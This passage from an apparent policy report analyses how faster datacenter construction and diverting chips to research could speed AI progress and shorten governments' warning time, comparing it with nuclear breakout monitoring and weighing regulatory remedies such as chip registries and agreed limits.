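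Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The later estimate for OpenAI implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. A wrong but constant ratio wouldn't change their result, but a ratio that shifted over the decade could, especially in the version that counts large experiments.

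The value of faster datacenter construction depends on how much compute limits research. At a ρ of −0.2, with labour no longer scarce, 1.85 times the compute raises the maximum pace of research from 32 to 59 times today's. At a ρ of 0, the same increase in compute for experiments speeds up research only 1.36-fold. So if the sceptics are right that compute holds research back, a software explosion is less likely but new datacenters are more valuable.

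### What newer evidence adds

One way around a shortage of compute is to choose experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this on eight research tasks, such as picking training data for a language model. The model being tested only decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A second AI model, the same in every run, writes the code and runs the experiments on a single H100 for at most 40 hours.

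Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If that attempt needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. If this improvement carried over to research inside the labs, less than three months of it would increase effective experimental compute as much as the eight-month cut in construction time.

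Halving the computing an AI needs might help a lab more than doubling its chips. The more efficient AI gets the same result in half the time, whereas twice as many chips let the lab run more experiments at once but don't shorten the wait for each result.

But the labs' own problems are harder. TasteVal's tasks are easy to score, fit on one chip and are already chosen for the model, so they don't test whether it can find a problem worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few for a statistically significant result. The quality of models' final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. None of 540 of the models' submissions contained a component that was new to the literature.

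*TasteVal* therefore supports Davidson's claim that good judgement can partly replace compute, but only over a roughly twofold range of compute. The maximum pace of AI progress depends on how well judgement can replace compute far beyond that range.

Limited evidence from inside one lab suggests the opposite. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an evaluation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The pace of Anthropic's progress, measured on an internal version of the ECI, doubled between October 2025 and October 2026. Staff informally estimated that AI had made researchers 12 times as productive. A compute bottleneck would produce this gap between the gain in labour and the gain in pace. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Anthropic's stock of chips grew over the same year, so the figures can't show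 whether compute was the bottleneck.

Other researchers have asked whether the software loop could sustain itself with no new chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled research as a set of tasks that AI gradually takes over, and found a software explosion in 49% of simulations. An explosion requires AI to become able to do more of the tasks and to do them with less computing. The second condition is harder to meet. The central estimate is that each doubling of research effort yields 1.07 doublings in the work a given stock of chips can do, barely above the 1.0 needed for progress to sustain itself, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52.

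New datacenters would help directly with this second condition, because twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers. A single increase wouldn't change the 1.07, so it would speed up a self-sustaining loop but wouldn't make a fading loop self-sustaining. Steady growth in compute could keep progress going even if the loop was too weak to sustain itself. Tadepalli's model leaves out limits on experiments, so 49% is probably too high if the sceptics are right about those limits.

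Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a 15% gain in research productivity per extra ECI point, and estimated that recent models had delivered about 9% at most. Jaffe and Sherburn argue that this estimate left out the gains from better experimental judgement. With those gains included, the loop would sustain itself over most of the plausible range if AI did all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

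### Moving chips that already exist

An AI company that wants more research compute quickly doesn't have to build anything. It can take chips that are answering customers' questions and use them for research instead. If a lab uses a fraction s of its compute for customers and moves all of it, its research compute grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

A lab that splits its compute evenly between research and other work would double its research compute by moving all of it to research. That is slightly more than the 1.85-fold gain from cutting construction time by eight months, which a lab could match by moving about 46% of its chips. OpenAI's 100-fold shift towards coding agents took six months, while even a modular hall takes 14 months to build once the permits are in place.

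At its May 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic would lose about $4 billion a month if it cut off every customer to free up chips for research, and it would still have to pay for those chips. A lab would therefore probably move only part of its capacity, or move it for only a few months. Chips that serve customers may also be spread over many sites, which suits extra copies of a model and small experiments better than one large training run.

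A lab can also rent chips from other companies, as Anthropic did when it took over the first Colossus site. The leading labs probably use only a minority of the world's AI compute, so in principle they could gain far more by outbidding other users than by building faster, though they could make this gain only once.

### When a construction surge would be decisive

A construction surge would matter most if it came before takeoff. If Davidson is right that AI could make three years of progress in one, a company that broke ground on a modular hall when the acceleration began would open it two months after that year ended. During that year, labs would have to rely on chips they already had, could rent or could divert from customers. A surge in the two preceding years would determine how much compute they started with, and therefore how many AI researchers they could run.

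In a slower takeoff, the rate at which new compute is added would matter more than the amount available at the start. If software progress becomes limited by compute, research can speed up only as fast as chips and datacenters arrive. Over two years, capacity that doubles every six months grows 16-fold, compared with about sixfold at the current rate. A sustained change of that size could be decisive, but it requires more chip factories and power plants as well as faster datacenter construction.

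Extra compute could also have a disproportionate effect if labs have algorithms they can't yet use. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for training models have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so some improvements may help only in very large training runs. In an extreme version of this idea, once algorithms are ahead of compute, capability grows with the square of training compute, so a 1.85-fold increase has the effect of a 3.4-fold one. But labs choose which algorithms to develop, and may have favoured large-scale ones because they expected to have the chips.

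The surge would be minor if chips or power limited how fast computing power could grow, or if AI research were short of something else, such as good training data or people who can judge which problems are worth solving.

The effect also depends on who gets the new capacity. If every builder adopts modular construction at about the same time, each lab gets its compute roughly eight months earlier and their relative positions barely change. If only one lab gets the early capacity, it has 1.85 times the compute it would otherwise have had, while its rivals stay on the old schedule. Cunningham and colleagues warn that once AI progress speeds up further progress, even a small lead in technical skill could grow into a large gap in capability. A lead in compute could plausibly do the same.

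## How much warning would governments have?

Warning time is the time between the first sign of a build-up that outsiders can see and the moment the owner can use the new capacity. A government that wants to respond has to notice the project, decide what to do and carry out its decision within that time. Faster construction shortens warning time but does not speed up the government's response.

Most AI rules in force today would still work with less warning, because they apply to models rather than buildings. Treaties and deterrence plans that depend on detecting a build-up early would be weakened most, but so far these are only proposals. Watching construction sites also gives no warning when a lab switches chips it already runs from serving customers to research.

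### Fourteen months to respond

Suppose a government needs 3 months to detect a datacenter project, 6 to decide on a response and 5 to carry it out, for a total of 14. If the first sign of the project appears when construction starts and construction takes 18 months, the response takes effect 4 months before the datacenter is finished. If construction takes 8 months, the response takes effect 6 months after the chips start running.

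Deciding and acting take 11 months in this example, but real governments vary a lot. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took about 12 months from its introduction in January 2025 to its entry into force in January 2026. The EU's AI Act took more than four years from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 until its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A president can sign an order in a day, though companies may challenge it in court.

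The margin also depends on which sign counts as the first. The table applies the 14-month response to SemiAnalysis's construction estimates and to the dates of xAI's Colossus 2.

| Project | First visible sign | Warning time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional 50 MW hall | Permit application | 34.5 months | 20.5 months to spare |
| Conventional 50 MW hall | Land clearing | 22 | 8 to spare |
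| Fully modular hall | Permit application | 26.5 | 12.5 to spare |
| Fully modular hall | Land clearing | 14 | None |
| Colossus 2, first gigawatt | Land clearing | About 15.5 | 1.5 to spare |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | Land clearing | Under 8 | More than 6 short |

Public permit applications add about a year of warning, which is more than factory methods take away. A government that speeds up permitting to help its AI companies also shortens the notice that everyone else gets. But permit applications are a weak signal, because developers often file under unfamiliar subsidiaries and many approved projects never go ahead.

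### The nuclear comparison

Arms control has a similar measure called breakout time, which is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. Making that much from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work, and each of Iran's basic centrifuges did a little under one unit a year. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep enriching uranium with about 5,000 of these machines, which would have needed about a year. Four times as many would have needed about three months. Negotiators wanted a year because they thought it would leave time to detect a violation and respond.

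The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, bases its detection goals on how quickly a country could turn each material into part of a weapon.

| Material | Time to turn it into a weapon component | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
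| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors check the most dangerous materials most often. The agency aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within one month, but a country could convert the plutonium into weapon components in less time than that, so meeting the goal doesn't guarantee a warning in time. Under an equivalent system for compute, inspections would become more frequent as build times fell.

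The comparison with nuclear monitoring is limited in several ways. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, but there is no agreed equivalent for compute. Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, while AI datacenters are used mostly for ordinary work. No international agency has a legal right to inspect datacenters like the one inspectors have to enter declared nuclear sites.

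Breakout also starts from an existing plant, whereas building a datacenter is more like building a new enrichment plant. The closest AI equivalent of breakout is a lab switching its running chips to research, which could happen within days and would not be visible in satellite images.

### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI thinks a gigawatt AI project is much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. Satellites can photograph the datacenter's outdoor cooling equipment. Construction also involves thousands of people from many companies, too many to vet. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025.

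Outside monitoring has improved quickly. When Epoch AI launched its public database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered. Its coverage has since roughly tripled, but most of its sites are still American, so it would be more useful for warning China about the United States than for warning the United States about China.

Satellite images and permit filings give limited early warning. Coarse images arrive about every three days if the sky is clear, but Epoch AI gets sharp ones only sporadically. Permit filings are snapshots, so by the time one shows a site passing a gigawatt, the site may already have reached 1.2 or 1.5 GW. Estimates based on chillers could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction because a chiller's capacity depends on its fan speed, although Epoch's estimates have been much closer where it could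 check them.

The most informative evidence also appears late. Cleared land doesn't show how large a datacenter will be or what it is for. Epoch allows 150 days between roof and first operation, so if analysts could judge a site's size only once its roof was on and its chillers were arriving, they would have roughly five months before it opened. A 14-month response started then would finish about nine months after the opening. Analysts also often don't know who is using a finished datacenter's compute.

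A builder who wanted to avoid attention could split a gigawatt across twenty 50 MW sites, each of which would look like an ordinary datacenter. Epoch expects companies to keep training their largest models at single sites for now, because linking distant sites adds points of failure. A government that wanted to hide its work might accept the added risk of failure.

Governments can learn less from watching a building site when the datacenter's modules are made in factories. Fully modular construction cuts field labour by about 63%, so fewer workers could leak information. The modules look the same whoever buys them, and an owner can stockpile them in warehouses. Fluidstack wants to finish sites six months after breaking ground, which is eight months sooner than the government in the example needs. Nvidia's 14-day installation would give governments almost no warning if the owner had already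 prepared the campus's land, foundations and power.

Buyers wait more than 12 months for some modules, and longer for large transformers and turbines, so suppliers know about a project long before a satellite can see it. Anyone can buy satellite images, but only a supplier's own government can easily demand to see its order book. Outside researchers and countries without such suppliers would lose the most warning.

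### Rules that depend on models

| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | Need for construction warning | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and state laws | Compute used to train a model | Low | EU and California in force; New York due in January 2027 |
| Company safety frameworks | Test results | Low | In use; California requires large developers to publish and follow one |
| Staged capability limits | A model's score | Low, but needs access to labs | Proposal |
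| Treaty capping or pausing compute | Size of a country's or company's build-up | High | None |
| Deterrence by sabotage | A rival's large project | Very high | Proposal |

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations counts as a possible systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers from August 2026. California's threshold is 10²⁶. Developers that exceed it and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

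These laws would still apply if compute surged, but regulators would have less time to act during training. If chips run at a third of their peak speed, the 100,000 H100-equivalents at the first Colossus site in September 2024 would have taken about 35 days to reach 10²⁶ calculations. The 1.4 million that Epoch AI expected at Colossus 2 would take two and a half days, and would reach the EU's threshold in six hours. At that speed, a two-week deadline gives useful notice only if the developer reports its plans before training starts.

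Faster construction would also bring more models over the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In its aggressive scenario, where labs avoid bureaucratic delays and build infrastructure faster than expected, the total reaches 528 by 2030. These counts exclude models that developers never disclose. Regulators would have to raise the threshold or assess hundreds of models.

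President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report any computing cluster above 10²⁰ calculations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s, and its location. Reports made when a company began acquiring a cluster would have given the government notice before any training began. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

Company frameworks depend on testing at the right time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. They also say how and when they will test for these capabilities. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, and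 at least every three months.

Tests triggered by growth in compute happen sooner when compute surges, unlike tests on a fixed schedule. Suppose a lab's effective training compute grows 12-fold a year, fivefold from more computing power and about 2.5-fold from better algorithms. If the lab tests after every fourfold increase, it normally tests every 6.7 months. If faster construction gives it a one-time 1.85-fold jump, the next test comes after 3.7 months. If the lab instead tests every six months, its effective compute normally grows 3.5-fold between tests, but 6.4-fold if the jump falls in between.

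### Staged limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present the limits as a condition for continuing to build AI, because they want people to stay in control of it.

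They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A limit on perplexity would apply however quickly a lab got its chips and whether or not anyone had seen the datacenter being built, so a surge in compute would only bring the lab to the limit sooner.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to using perplexity. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches them to solve problems and write code. He also argued that it is easy to game and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

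OpenAI's history supports the objection about reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same on perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all the progress in between. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR researcher who considers perplexity a much better measure than compute alone because much of the recent speedup comes from using compute more efficiently.

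For now, AI labs mostly regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal requirements, but its text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

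Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all. He accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead when it called for a slower race. A limit set by today's leader could protect its lead. The proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI could still be useful, but a regulator would have to choose the numbers.

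### Treaties and deterrence

Treaties that cap compute need much more warning. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) called for hard limits on the computation anyone could use to train and run AI systems. A country that signed such a treaty would want to know that it could detect a violation and respond before the violator gained much from it. If a rival could fit out a prepared campus in weeks, inspectors would have to count chips and modules before delivery.

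The politics are difficult too. Just after the accord, The Star reported that Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Amodei (2026) welcomed the two governments' steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could help after an accident but wouldn't reveal a construction programme. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have called for an international body that could slow development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

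Deterrence depends on warning most of all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff in which each power expects its rivals to sabotage any project that could give it decisive AI dominance. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on datacenters. Preparing a cyberattack might take weeks, much less time than passing a law, but the attacker still has to find the right target.

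Short warning times would make this standoff more dangerous. A state that expects 18 months of warning can wait until it knows what a rival's site is for. With eight months, it may feel pressure to attack on the evidence of cleared land and a large equipment order. It could also attack the wrong datacenter, since the rival might be doing the research that matters at another site with older chips.

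### Four ways to get more time

The next table returns to the 8-month build and shows which part of the problem each remedy would change. The numbers are illustrative.

| Remedy | Warning time | Detect | Decide | Act | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 short |
| Chip registry | 8 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 short |
| Notice of switchgear orders | 15 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 to spare |
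| Limits agreed in advance | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 | None |
| Agreed limits with automatic triggers | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 to spare |

With a chip registry, a government would record who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is, starting at the factory, and owners would report every transfer. This is practical for new chips because few companies make them. The main objection is that a registry doesn't show what a chip is being used for, so a lab could move its whole fleet from serving customers to research without changing any entry. The government would also have to find the millions of chips that companies have already sold, including smuggled ones.

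Tracking equipment orders gives earlier notice. If switchgear takes 12 months to arrive and crews need it in month 5 of the build, the company has to order it 7 months before breaking ground. But hospitals, factories and utilities buy the same equipment, so an order doesn't prove that the buyer is building an AI datacenter. Speculative orders, like some of those for turbines, would cause more false alarms. A company that already had the equipment in stock wouldn't need to place a new order.

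Agreeing on limits in advance removes the time needed to decide. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out several ways to do it, and its authors think the US government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation:

- **A pause.** For example, companies would have to spend all their compute on serving customers.
- **Minimum shares of compute.** A company might have to spend 70% on outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for making its models more capable.
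- **An age limit.** Companies could use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A cap on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government would limit it, perhaps to 1% a month.

A sudden increase in compute would weaken the minimum shares. If a company's compute grew 1.85-fold, the amount it could use to improve its models under the 5% limit would grow 1.85-fold too. To keep that amount from growing, the regulator would have to cut the share to 2.7%. The age limit would be less affected because it doesn't depend on how many chips a company has.

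The main objection to limits agreed in advance is that nobody knows where to set them. AI Futures Project also concedes that fixed shares slow progress most at lower levels of capability, when extra time is worth least. A cap on risk would target the danger more directly, but assessors could misjudge the risk, and companies would press them to lower their estimates.

An automatic trigger would also shorten the time needed to act. For example, a law could require chipmakers to suspend deliveries to any company that exceeded its registered capacity, without waiting for a new vote or order. False alarms are the main problem. SemiAnalysis estimates that about three-quarters of the capacity requested from the Texas grid operator was speculative, so a trigger based on those requests would have been wrong about most of it. A trigger set high enough to avoid such mistakes might go off too late.

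Of these remedies, only an age limit, a compute share and a cap on risk deal with chips that a lab already runs, and all three need someone inside the company to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing, among other things, how a lab divides its compute. A sudden shift towards research would show up in those figures if the lab reported them honestly and often enough.

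Giving an outside evaluator access to confidential information doesn't guarantee that the public will be warned. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors. A regulator would know more than the public if a law gave it the right to see the full version.

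### The case for building fast

Supporters of faster construction argue that more compute makes society more resilient. According to OpenAI, Brockman has described a "defenders window", a limited period when frontier AI can help defenders. Defenders with more compute could find and fix more software flaws before similar capabilities eventually reach many others, including through open models. The argument is strongest for compute that goes to defenders. Extra capacity used to train a more capable model could bring the next threat sooner.

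OpenAI also argues that the future will be safer if power is widely distributed. More datacenters could make AI cheaper and reduce the need to ration it. But faster construction doesn't determine who gets the capacity, and a few companies place most of the large orders. If only one of them could build quickly, it would gain power at the others' expense.

Another argument is that holding compute back can produce a larger jump later. Suppose a government stops labs from using new capacity for 18 months while chipmakers keep doubling total compute every nine months. When the government lifts the restriction, labs get four times as much compute at once. Gradual growth would give them more chances to notice problems. A limit on chip production wouldn't create the same build-up, but it would be harder to agree on.

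Slow construction has a similar effect when chip production continues, because finished chips pile up in warehouses. A company with a large stock of chips and modules could then bring them into use at once. Using the stock as it builds up would avoid that jump in computing power.

Shorter projects would also make a halt take effect sooner. Suppose a government banned new projects but let builders finish existing ones. If capacity is doubling every nine months and each hall takes 22 months to build, the unfinished halls would multiply capacity by 5.4 before growth stopped, compared with 2.9 for 14-month builds and 1.85 for 8-month builds. This is the best safety argument for faster construction, but it applies only if a government is willing to impose a halt, and faster construction would also help a company that broke the ban.

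The main counterargument is that safety work takes time at every stage of development, as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* explains. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Where compute limits AI progress, cutting eight months from datacenter construction uses up part of that time. Pachocki has warned that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

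Slowing American companies could let Chinese ones catch up, which is why Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips. AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. This effect would be smaller if Chinese labs came to rely less on American work.

The US government currently favours building more datacenters. Trump backed the expansion alongside a voluntary AI safety pact, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

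### Will chip supply keep warning times long anyway?

Chip factories take two years or more to expand, so the world's compute can't surge as soon as builders learn to put up datacenter halls faster. A handful of companies make the chips, the memory and the chipmaking machines, so governments that watched them could see a large expansion coming well over 14 months ahead. Getting power takes almost as long where a site depends on a new grid connection.

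This is a good reason not to expect the world total to jump without warning. It is less reassuring about any one company or country, which can grow by taking chips from other buyers, as Anthropic did when it rented xAI's first Colossus site. The chips sold but not yet running at the end of 2025 were also enough to fill three to six sites of the size Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach, though most were probably still being delivered as usual.
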